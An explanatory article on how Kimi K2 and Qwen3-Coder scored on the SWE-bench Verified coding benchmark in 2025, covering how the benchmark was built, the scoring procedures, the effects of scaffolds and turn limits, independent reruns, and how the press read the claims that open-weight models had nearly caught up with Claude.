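# Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified (2025): reported scores, independent checks and the gap to closed models

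## The benchmark, and where open models stood before July 2025

In July 2025, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba released Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, downloadable large language models for programming and other work. Moonshot AI reported 65.8% for Kimi K2, and Alibaba reported up to 69.6% for Qwen3-Coder, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in Python software. The American company Anthropic had reported about 72.5% for its best models, which run only on its own and its partners' servers. Many people concluded that downloadable models had nearly caught up in agentic software engineering, in which the model itself explores the code, runs commands and makes the edits. Whether they had depends a good deal on how each score was produced and how far behind downloadable models were in June.

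An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its output. The developer doesn't have to release the training data or code, and these usually stay secret. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding model, is an exception, released with its dataset, training code and test logs. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or approved partners. For instance, customers can use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

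### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each starting from a bug report or request that the maintainers of a public Python project have already dealt with. In one task, a user of the algebra library SymPy found that the function `kernS`, which turns a line of text into an algebraic expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The user filed a report, which GitHub calls an issue, with the input, the call and the resulting error, an `UnboundLocalError` at the line `hit = kern in s`. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task.

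The model gets the text of the issue and SymPy's whole source code repository as it stood just before the fix. It doesn't get the fix or the tests used to grade its work.

A language model only produces text, so the tester wraps it in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the output. Each cycle in which the model issues a command and receives the result is called a turn. Scaffolds can be very small. For an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic used a prompt, a tool for shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. Each run continued until the model finished or exceeded the amount of text it could take in.

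A sensible run on the SymPy task would go roughly like this. The model opens `sympy/core/sympify.py`, the file identified by the import line in the issue, and finds `kernS`. It runs the user's example and gets the same crash, which happens because Python reads the variable `kern` before it has been given a value. The model works out when `kern` does get a value, changes the code so that the line that crashed no longer runs without one, and tries the example again. A careful run also includes SymPy's existing tests. When the model stops, the scaffold saves the difference between the old and new files as the patch.

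To grade a patch, the test program applies it and runs two sets of tests from the project's own history. The first set, FAIL_TO_PASS, holds tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. In the SymPy task, the developers had added a check that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`, so a patch that only stopped the crash and returned something else would fail. The second set, PASS_TO_PASS, holds tests that passed both before and after the human fix, and it catches patches that break something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes, regardless of the quality of the code. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

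### Choosing the 500 tasks

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects, and some are nearly impossible. In one task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reported that an option called `copy` had no effect. To pass, a model had to make the library issue a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers chose in a later discussion, which the model could not see.

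To weed out such cases, OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python screen 1,699 of the tasks. Each task was graded separately by three of them, from 0 to 3, on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. The worst of the three grades counted, and a 2 or higher on either question disqualified the task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the roughly 540 left, it chose the final 500 by keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could and drawing the rest at random. The filtering roughly doubled the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one, each with the best scaffold available.

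Most of the tasks are small repairs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examined the reviewers' estimates of how long each task would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. The reviewers estimated that 39% of the tasks would take under 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three tasks were expected to take more than four hours. The human fixes changed five lines on average in the quickest group and 14 in the next. The estimates may be too low, because when the evaluation group METR had engineers attempt four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks are very few, and it is unclear how well those engineers knew the code.

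Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks and new features 9%. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django, and five projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. All of this material is public, so Brand and Denain thought it safe to assume that models had been trained on the code, and even the issues. A high score therefore showed that a model could make small, well-described repairs in famous Python projects. It was much weaker evidence that the model could work on a company's private code or design something new. OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*).

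### Attempts, selectors and turn limits

Two scores on the same 500 tasks can come from very different procedures. The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@5 is the share it solves at least once in five attempts, and other numbers work the same way. Pass@5 is never lower than pass@1 and is usually much higher, but it overstates how useful the model is in practice, because someone has to know which of the five patches is correct.

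In best-of-N, the realistic version of multi-attempt scoring, the system generates several patches per task, and a selector without access to the hidden tests picks one to submit. Together AI ran DeepSWE 16 times on every task. The average attempt solved 42.2% of tasks, at least one of the 16 attempts solved 71.0%, and the selector's choice solved 59%. The selector therefore achieved a bit under 60% of the improvement over the average attempt that a perfect selector would have achieved.

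Turn limits also affect scores. In *Devstral* (2025), Rozière, Neubig, Guinet and colleagues tested a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI with caps of 30, 50 and 100 turns per attempt. It resolved 36.8%, 46.8% and 46.8% of tasks, respectively. The 30-turn cap cut off many runs that would have succeeded, but raising the cap from 50 to 100 did not improve the score.

The largest differences come from whether the evaluation is agentic. In an agentic evaluation, the model chooses its own steps and uses tools, as in the SymPy run above. In an Agentless evaluation, named after a 2024 system, the model follows a fixed procedure in which it finds the files that need changing, writes a patch, and writes a test that reproduces the bug.

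Agentless systems usually lean on best-of-N too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, describe the version that Moonshot used for Kimi-Dev-72B, an open-weight model that preceded K2. For each task the model writes 40 patches and 40 test files. The system throws out test files that fail to show any bug in the original code, runs the remaining ones with and without each patch, and gives patch $i$ the score

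$$S_i = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{FP}(i,j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{F}(j)} + \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{PP}(i,j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{P}(j)}$$

Here $\mathrm{F}(j)$ and $\mathrm{P}(j)$ are the numbers of tests in file $j$ that fail and pass on the unpatched code. $\mathrm{FP}(i,j)$ counts the failing tests that pass after patch $i$, and $\mathrm{PP}(i,j)$ counts the passing tests that still pass. The first fraction rewards fixing the bug, and the second rewards not breaking code that already worked. The patch with the highest score goes to the real grader. Kimi-Dev-72B resolved 48.0% of tasks with one patch and one test per task, and 60.4% with 40 of each.

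### The standings before July 2025

The scores below are out of date. By September 2026, the top entries on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, including DeepSeek's, scored 96 to 97%.

In May 2025 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reported 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 72.5% for Claude Opus 4. Both models were tested on all 500 tasks with only a shell tool and an editing tool, and without extended thinking (a mode in which the model writes out long reasoning before it acts). With best-of-N, which selects one of several attempts at each task, the scores rose to 80.2% and 79.4%. The two single-attempt scores differ by one task. If the 500 tasks are treated as a random sample of such work, a score around 70% has a standard error of about two points, so gaps of two points or less mean little.

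In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2025) examined 79 entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard and found that most of the best ones used closed models, chiefly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The comparison Moonshot published with K2 in July, in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), includes several rivals that Moonshot ran itself, with one agentic attempt per task. OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 resolved 54.6%. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3-0324, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, resolved 38.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B resolved 34.4%. The Claude figures in the same table are Anthropic's own. In that table, the best earlier open-weight model was 34 points behind Claude.

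That table left out several open-weight models with higher scores. Mistral AI and All Hands AI, the company behind the OpenHands scaffold, had announced Devstral on 20 May 2025 (Wang and Neubig, 2025, *Devstral*), advertising a score of 46.8%. The technical report shows that this figure allowed up to three tries per task. The model scored 43.0% after the first try, then got a second on 191 tasks and a third on 121. DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May. Its model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025), gives a score of 57.6% with the Agentless procedure. Kimi-Dev-72B, released in June, scored 60.4% with the same procedure, and DeepSWE followed on 2 July.

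| Model | Weights | Procedure | Resolve rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | agentic, one attempt | 72.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | agentic, one attempt | 72.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | agentic, one attempt | 54.6% | Kimi Team |
| Devstral | open | agentic, first of up to three attempts | 43.0% | *Devstral* |
| DeepSWE | open | agentic, one attempt (mean of 16 runs) | 42.2% | Together AI |
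| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | open | agentic, one attempt | 38.8% | Kimi Team |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | open | agentic, one attempt | 34.4% | Kimi Team |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | agentic, best-of-N | 80.2% | Anthropic |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | open | Agentless, 40 patches and 40 tests | 60.4% | Yang and colleagues |
| DeepSWE | open | agentic, best-of-16 | 59% | Together AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | open | Agentless, 40 patches and 40 tests | 57.6% | Yang and colleagues |

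Moonshot chose to compare K2 only with models running without extended thinking. This explains the absence of R1-0528, Kimi-Dev-72B and DeepSWE, which all reason at length, but it doesn't obviously explain the absence of Devstral.

Kimi-Dev's 60.4% was 12 points below Claude's 72.7%, but this understates the gap because Kimi-Dev's score came from choosing among 40 patches and Claude's from a single attempt. Kimi-Dev trailed Claude's own best-of-N score by 20 points, though the two systems still worked in different ways. On single agentic attempts, the kind of test behind K2's 65.8%, Devstral trailed Claude by about 30 points. Including the omitted models therefore narrows the gap only a little on single agentic attempts, but considerably if both sides can select among many patches.

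Much of the gap between the older open-weight models and Claude seems to have come from the agentic part of the work. The Kimi Team also tested the same models with an Agentless procedure that used one patch and no tests. Claude Opus 4 resolved 53.0%, Qwen3-235B-A22B 39.4% and DeepSeek-V3-0324 36.6%, a far narrower spread than in the agentic test. When free to use tools, Opus 4 scored nearly 20 points higher, DeepSeek-V3 about two points higher and Qwen3 five points lower. The Claude comparison mixes Anthropic's scaffold with Moonshot's, so the exact sizes of these differences are somewhat uncertain.

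R1-0528 fits the same pattern, resolving 33% when Brand and Denain ran it as an agent with Epoch AI's tools, against the 57.6% that DeepSeek had reported. In their runs, some models often failed to call the tools properly, which ended the attempt. Kimi-Dev-72B could work as an agent only after further training on about 5,000 recorded agent runs. Yang and colleagues then measured 48.6% on a single attempt.

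## Two releases in July 2025: training, scores and test conditions

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025 (Reuters, *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave*, 2025; CGTN, *China's Moonshot AI launches 1T-parameter model, open-sourced at release*, 2025). Alibaba announced Qwen3-Coder on 22 July.

Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder are both mixture-of-experts models. Their networks contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion per token, with eight of its 384 experts active. Alibaba's model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, has 480 billion parameters and uses 35 billion per token, with eight of its 160 experts active.

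This design reduces computation but not memory use. At full precision, Qwen3-Coder takes up 960 GB, according to Unsloth's *Qwen3-Coder*, a guide to running the model locally. Anyone could download these models, but using them usually meant renting servers or paying a hosting company.

Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies modify the model and sell products built on it. Moonshot used a modified MIT licence for Kimi K2, which Willison called "janky" because it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Moonshot published both the finished model and the base model, the version before any training in following instructions or using tools, whereas Alibaba published only the finished model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Qwen-Coder* found no documentation of the Alibaba model's training data.

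### Training on GitHub issues

Moonshot first trained Kimi K2 to predict text on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Coder on 7.5 trillion, 70% of them code. Both companies then trained their models to work as agents, which set the two apart from most earlier open-weight models.

*Kimi K2* describes how Moonshot trained the model to use software tools. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and used language models to write tasks that required them. Other models simulated the users and the tools' responses. A judge model then checked each run against a list of success criteria, and Moonshot trained K2 on the runs that passed. For programming tasks, where a simulated response could easily be wrong, Moonshot ran real code.

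The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Moonshot used GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) to build practice environments, each with a problem description and executable tests. Every attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run commands without damaging anything else. Moonshot's system could run over 10,000 sandboxes at once.

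For each problem $x$, the model produces $K$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. Training then adjusts the model to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward across the attempts, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities the model assigns to an attempt before and after the update, and $\tau$ is a positive constant that limits the size of the change. The bracket is zero when the logarithm equals $(r_i - \bar r)/\tau$, so the update makes attempts with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely.

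Suppose a patch earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempts get a push of $+0.75/\tau$ and the failed ones $-0.25/\tau$. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A company therefore needs a very large supply of problems that its model solves only some of the time, and enough sandboxes to try each one repeatedly.

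Alibaba disclosed less. Its model team, Qwen, described two rounds of reinforcement learning in its launch post. The first used a broad set of coding tasks with automatically generated tests. In the second, the model worked on software-engineering problems over many turns, planning, calling tools and responding to the results. Up to 20,000 environments ran in parallel on Alibaba's cloud for this round.

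A SWE-bench task is also a GitHub issue with tests attached, so both companies trained on the same kind of problem as the benchmark. This training probably explains much of the improvement. Kimi K2 scored 14 points higher as an agent than with the fixed Agentless procedure, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gained only two points from the same change and Alibaba's older Qwen3-235B lost five. But neither company published a comparison that isolates the effect of this training, so how many points it added is unknown.

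It is also unclear whether any practice problems came from the twelve projects in the benchmark. Moonshot's technical report mentions removing test material from the training data only for another coding test, Aider-Polyglot.

An agent also has to write its tool calls in an exact format. Moonshot found that K2 occasionally got this wrong, and built a module called the enforcer, which restricts the model's output to valid formats whenever it starts a tool call. Unsloth had to repair Qwen3-Coder's tool calling after the release, and wrote that the fault affected every uploaded copy, not just its own. Someone who downloaded either model and ran it with different software could therefore get a worse agent than the one the company had tested.

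### Kimi K2 beside Claude

Moonshot published three SWE-bench Verified scores for K2, along with results on related tests.

| Test | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Source of Claude scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Agentless, one patch, no tests | 51.8% | 50.2% | 53.0% | Moonshot |
| Verified, agentic, one attempt | 65.8% | 72.7% | 72.5% | Anthropic |
| Verified, agentic, best-of-N | 71.6% | 80.2% | 79.4% | Anthropic |
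| SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.3% | 51.0% | – | Moonshot |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 18.3% | 29.2% | – | Moonshot |
| SWE-Lancer | 39.1% | 40.8% | – | Moonshot |

All the models ran without extended thinking. Moonshot capped K2's output at 8,192 tokens, or 16,384 for the Agentless test. In the agentic tests, K2 had a shell and a file editor, a setup much like the one Anthropic used to test Claude. Anthropic reported Claude's agentic scores on Verified, but Moonshot ran the Claude tests for the Agentless row.

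When the fixed procedure dictated the steps, K2 scored between the two Claude models, so it was about as good as they were at writing a patch under those conditions. When the models chose their own steps, K2 scored 6.9 points below Sonnet 4 on a single attempt and 8.6 below with best-of-N. Some of that difference may come from the scaffolds, since Anthropic had tuned its own for Claude.

K2 reached 71.6% by producing several patches per task and having an "internal scoring model" pick one, according to Moonshot's model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct*. The technical report doesn't give the number of patches. Anthropic had described its own higher scores in nearly the same words in May, and Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called that presentation "arguably misleading" because customers had no access to the system behind those scores. The same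 criticism applies to K2, because the scoring model wasn't included with its downloadable weights. Even with several attempts per task, K2 scored about a point lower than Anthropic reported for Claude's single attempts.

K2 trailed Sonnet 4 by very different margins on the two tests in other programming languages. It was only 3.7 points behind on SWE-bench Multilingual, but on Multi-SWE-bench, another collection of GitHub issues in several languages, Sonnet 4 solved over one and a half times as many tasks. Much of that second gap may come from the test setup. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Instruct 0905*, the model card for a September update, listed the July version of K2 at 31.3% on Multi-SWE-bench and Sonnet 4 at 35.7%. The models were the same, so the change in scores presumably came from different testing conditions.

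### Converting points into tasks

Each of the 500 tasks is worth 0.2 points. Kimi K2's 65.8% means it solved 329 tasks, and its 6.9-point gap to Sonnet 4 is about 35 tasks. Anthropic's scores of 72.7% and 72.5% equal 363.5 and 362.5 tasks, which a single run can't produce, so they are probably averages over several runs.

If the 500 tasks again count as a random sample of such work, the standard error for a resolve rate $p$ on $n$ tasks is

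$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.658 \times 0.342}{500}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 points. An approximate 95% range for K2 runs from 61.6% to 70.0%.

The uncertainty in the gap between two models depends on the errors in both scores. If those errors were independent, the standard error of the gap between K2 and Sonnet 4 would be $\sqrt{2.1^2 + 2.0^2} \approx 2.9$ points. The 6.9-point gap is 2.4 times that, so chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

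This calculation overstates the error, because both models were tested on the same 500 tasks, and a task that is easy for one is likely to be easy for the other. Only tasks that one model solved and the other didn't affect the gap. If there were 100 of these (an invented but plausible number), the standard error of the gap would be about $\sqrt{100}/500$, or 2.0 points. The 6.9-point gap, about 35 tasks, would then be about 3.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. A one-point gap, or five tasks, would be half a standard error, which is too small to show which model is better.

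Repeating a test on the same tasks also changes the score, because a model can take different steps each time, but this effect seems to be smaller. Moonshot ran the September version of K2 five times and reported a standard deviation of 0.63 points, or about three tasks.

Differences in test conditions can change a score by more than the sampling error, as Alibaba's results illustrate.

### Claude in a different scaffold

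Alibaba tested the models with the same scaffold, OpenHands, and limited the number of turns. Unsloth's guide reproduces Alibaba's table, which also covers several other software benchmarks.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, OpenHands, 100 turns | 67.0% | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| Verified, OpenHands, 500 turns | 69.6% | – | 70.4% |
| Verified, developer's own scaffold | – | 65.8% | 72.7% |
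| SWE-bench Live | 26.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 54.7% | 47.3% | 53.3% |
| Multi-SWE-bench mini | 25.8% | 19.8% | 24.8% |
| Multi-SWE-bench flash | 27.0% | 20.7% | 25.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 37.5% | 30.0% | 35.5% |

*Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, also reports the 100-turn scores. Qwen said it achieved its result "without test-time scaling", meaning that it didn't choose among several attempts.

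Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% in Anthropic's scaffold, 70.4% in OpenHands with 500 turns, and 68.0% in OpenHands with 100 turns. K2's score hardly changed, at 65.8% in Moonshot's test and 65.4% in OpenHands with 100 turns. K2 therefore trailed Sonnet 4 by 35 tasks when each developer ran its own model, but by only 13 when both models ran in OpenHands with 100 turns.

Qwen3-Coder was five tasks behind Sonnet 4 at 100 turns and four behind at 500. Its best score was about 16 tasks below the 72.7% that Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.

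Both ways of comparing the models have advantages. A shared scaffold gives every model the same tools and turn limit, so the scores better reflect the models themselves. Those scores are also more useful to a company that wants to add a new model to its existing software. But a scaffold can suit one model better than another, and Anthropic's score shows what Claude could do with tools that suited it. GPT-4.1 also did worse in OpenHands, with 48.6% against the 54.6% in Moonshot's table, while DeepSeek-V3 got 38.8% in both. The scores for K2 and DeepSeek-V3 may have changed so little because Moonshot's tests already resembled OpenHands. In its technical report, Moonshot thanks the OpenHands team for help with the SWE-bench Verified evaluation.

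The turn limit also distorts the comparison between the two Chinese models. Qwen3-Coder's headline score of 69.6% is nearly four points above K2's 65.8%, but it comes from runs of up to 500 turns. At 100 turns the lead was 1.6 points, or eight tasks, which is within the sampling error. The higher limit helped Qwen3-Coder and Sonnet 4 about equally, adding 13 and 12 tasks respectively. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* later reported somewhat lower scores for Qwen3-Coder, 64.7% at 100 turns and 66.5% at 500.

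On the other tests, Qwen3-Coder and Sonnet 4 were never more than two points apart. Qwen3-Coder led on all three multi-language collections of GitHub issues and on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. Sonnet 4 led on SWE-bench Live, which uses more recent issues. Kimi K2 was behind both on every test where all three had scores, usually by five points or more outside SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba's figures therefore give much stronger support for a near-tie between Qwen3-Coder and Sonnet 4 than for one between K2 and Sonnet 4.

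One entry in the reproduced table looks like a mistake. It gives GPT-4.1 63.8% in a private scaffold, nine points above Moonshot's figure.

### How people read the scores

Moonshot wrote that K2 was "significantly closing the gap with Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet". That was fair for single agentic attempts, on which K2 trailed Claude by about seven points. The best earlier open-weight model in Moonshot's table trailed by 34. Devstral, which the table left out, trailed by about 26 on its advertised score of 46.8%, or about 30 counting only first attempts.

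On the day of the release, Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, called K2 "competitive with Claude 4 Opus". The launch chart that he shared showed K2's best-of-N score of 71.6%, less than a point below the 72.5% that Anthropic had reported for a single attempt by Opus 4. Compared like for like, K2 trailed by 6.7 points on single attempts and 7.8 with best-of-N.

Alibaba made the bolder claim, describing Qwen3-Coder's results on agentic tasks as "comparable to Claude Sonnet 4". The two models' results were comparable in OpenHands. The Batch found that Qwen3-Coder beat Sonnet 4 on six of 13 agentic tests. It concluded that American companies still led with closed models but that China's open-weight developers were "hot on their heels".

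The press mostly repeated the companies' numbers, though The Decoder's *Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date* attributed the comparison with Claude to Alibaba. VentureBeat's *Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct launches and it might be the best coding model yet* listed Qwen3-Coder's 67.0% and 69.6% next to 70.4% for Sonnet 4. It left out that the Sonnet 4 figure came from OpenHands with 500 turns, and it omitted Anthropic's own figure of 72.7%.

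VentureBeat also collected enthusiastic reactions to Qwen3-Coder. The researcher Sebastian Raschka wrote that it "might be the best coding model yet", and Wolfram Ravenwolf, an AI engineer who had connected it to Anthropic's Claude Code tool, called it "surely the best one currently". Ravenwolf's opinion is useful because he had tried the model, but a few early impressions aren't enough to rank models whose scores differ by a few percentage points. By 30 July, after several more releases, Willison was writing of a "truly impressive lineup of Chinese models".

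Doubts were rarer and mild. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in an essay also titled *Kimi K2*, praised the model, especially for its creative writing and low cost, but wrote that it was "not an overall SoTA [state-of-the-art] frontier model". He had seen few complaints from users but thought that various third-party benchmarks already made K2's shortfalls clear.

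## Independent reruns and fresh tasks from August 2025

Both models were free to download, so outsiders could check the scores on their own servers. In the closest published check of Qwen3-Coder, researchers at Nebius, a cloud-computing company, ran the model in OpenHands with the same two turn limits that Alibaba had used. Across repeated runs, it averaged 64.7% at 100 turns and 66.5% at 500, compared with the 67.0% and 69.6% that Alibaba had reported.

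Nebius used only 484 of the 500 tasks, because it had trouble applying the human fixes for the other 16 on its systems. Those 16 tasks can't explain the whole shortfall. If Qwen3-Coder had solved every one of them, its scores would have been

$$\frac{0.647 \times 484 + 16}{500} \approx 65.8\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.665 \times 484 + 16}{500} \approx 67.6\%$$

Even if all 16 omitted tasks were counted as solved, which is a very generous assumption, Alibaba's figures would still be higher by about six tasks at 100 turns and ten at 500. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks, though not necessarily the same ones, and calculated that this would move the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

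Assuming Qwen3-Coder would have solved the missing tasks at its usual rate, it fell short of its reported scores by 2.3 points at 100 turns and 3.1 at 500. The standard errors of Nebius's averages are only about half a point, so bad luck in its runs explains little of this. Alibaba may have reported a lucky run or used a slightly different setup. Still, the rerun confirms most of the claim, because outsiders using the public weights and a public scaffold came within about 16 tasks of the reported score. Nebius didn't run Claude, so it is unknown whether Sonnet 4's score in OpenHands would also have dropped.

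Nebius warned that results vary a lot with the configuration, and that the turn limit alone isn't enough to reproduce a score. It listed several other settings that matter:

- The OpenHands release. Nebius stayed on version 0.54.0 because the next one added a security setting that needed extra configuration.
- The format in which OpenHands passes earlier tool calls back to the model. Programs for running models expect different formats.
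- The handling of long histories. Nebius stopped OpenHands from cutting old steps when a run grew too long.
- The number of tasks running at once. With many in parallel, some test environments timed out before they were ready.
- The clean-up of finished patches. A grading program that isn't built for OpenHands can reject valid ones.

The large Qwen3-Coder formatted its tool calls correctly in these tests, but the 30-billion-parameter version didn't. Nebius had to add a repair step to match the score Alibaba had published for the smaller model.

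### The same models in other scaffolds

OpenHands is a fairly rich scaffold. The SWE-bench team maintains a much simpler one, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. The team announced it in July 2025 as 100 lines of Python. The team runs every model with the same configuration, which it doesn't tune for higher scores, so the results are useful for comparing models.

Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored lower in independent runs than in Anthropic's own tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a study of the benchmark's grading tests, reproduces the mini-SWE-agent leaderboard, which lists Opus 4 at 67.6% and Sonnet 4 at 64.8%. Anthropic had reported 72.5% and 72.7%. In August 2025, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark* reported 65.0% for Sonnet 4 with the SWE-agent scaffold and a limit of 150 turns. About eight points of Sonnet 4's advertised score therefore depended on Anthropic's setup.

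That copy of the leaderboard doesn't include Kimi K2 or Qwen3-Coder, but it does include GLM-4.5, a close rival that the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model in July 2025. GLM-4.5 scored 64.4% when Nebius ran it in OpenHands at 100 turns, practically the same as Qwen3-Coder, and 54.2% in mini-SWE-agent. It was under four points behind Sonnet 4 in OpenHands (based on the 68.0% in Alibaba's table) and more than ten points behind in mini-SWE-agent.

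Qwen3-Coder probably fell by a similar amount. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of the SWE-bench leaderboards, counts five Verified entries that use Qwen3 models, with a median of 55.4% and a best score of 69.6%, which matches Alibaba's result in OpenHands. The median entry could well be Qwen3-Coder in mini-SWE-agent, though the study's table doesn't identify the scaffold. *SWE-Touch* (2026), which tests how coding agents cope when a user edits the code during a run, measured 57.2% for Qwen3-Coder without such edits, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points over three runs. If the model scored around 55 to 57% in a minimal scaffold, it trailed Sonnet 4 by eight or nine points, rather than the one point in Alibaba's comparison.

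The main leaderboard allows a more direct comparison of K2 with Sonnet 4. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) reproduces the official scores of 107 entries, including entries from three scaffolds that teams had used with both models.

| Scaffold | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi | 71.2% | 74.6% | 3.4 |
| OpenHands | 65.4% | 70.4% | 5.0 |
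| SWE-agent | 53.4% | 66.6% | 13.2 |

K2's score varied by nearly 18 points depending on the scaffold. In SWE-agent, it scored barely above the 51.8% that Moonshot had measured with a fixed procedure and no tools. In Lingxi, it scored higher than Sonnet 4 did in OpenHands, so the scaffold could matter more than the model to someone choosing a system to buy.

The gaps in the table are rough because different teams submitted the entries, sometimes months apart. The K2 entry for SWE-agent came from CodeSweep, a company that may have configured the scaffold differently from the team that ran Sonnet 4. The Lingxi entry dates from October, after Moonshot had updated K2, and its label doesn't include the version. The two OpenHands scores are older than Alibaba's July table, which also includes them, so Alibaba may have copied them from the leaderboard. Alibaba's table lists the 70.4% as a 500-turn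 result and K2's 65.4% as a 100-turn result.

### Models trained for particular scaffolds

A minimal scaffold may understate what the open-weight models can do, because their developers trained them to work with richer tools. Early releases of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, whereas Moonshot and Alibaba had trained their models to make formal tool calls. The SWE-bench team switched to tool calls in version 2 and warns that scores from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable.

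Alibaba's Qwen team tested how far this kind of training carries over for the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). They trained a smaller successor on recorded agent runs, then tested it in the scaffold that produced the runs and in others. More training steadily raised scores in the same scaffold but helped much less in the others. Training on OpenHands runs carried over poorly to SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent runs carried over moderately well to OpenHands.

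The same team tested whether models could produce tool calls in the exact formats of five coding tools. Kimi K2 scored 100% in one, 81% in another and under 60% in the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the successor to Sonnet 4, averaged 85%, compared with 71% for K2. This is Alibaba's private test, but its results are consistent with K2's poor result in SWE-agent.

But closed models' scores can also depend on the scaffold. The Qwen team ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in up to three scaffolds, allowing 300 turns.

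| Model | Weights | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | open | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | open | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 73.2% | 70.8% | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | open | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 70.2% | 67.2% | 72.6% |

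Sonnet 4.5 lost 7.6 points between SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, more than any open-weight model in the table. It was ahead of all five in SWE-agent and behind four of them in mini-SWE-agent. Anyone wanting to show that open-weight models had caught up with Sonnet 4.5, or that they hadn't, could have done so by choosing the scaffold. (The SWE-bench team's own run of Sonnet 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent gave 70.6%, which would put it about level with the open models.)

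A minimal scaffold probably lowered the scores of mid-2025 open-weight models more than it lowered Sonnet 4's, but it isn't biased against open-weight models in general. It also doesn't limit scores much by itself, since the best models had passed 96% in mini-SWE-agent by September 2026. For a company with its own tools, a model that works well in only one scaffold is a weaker model.

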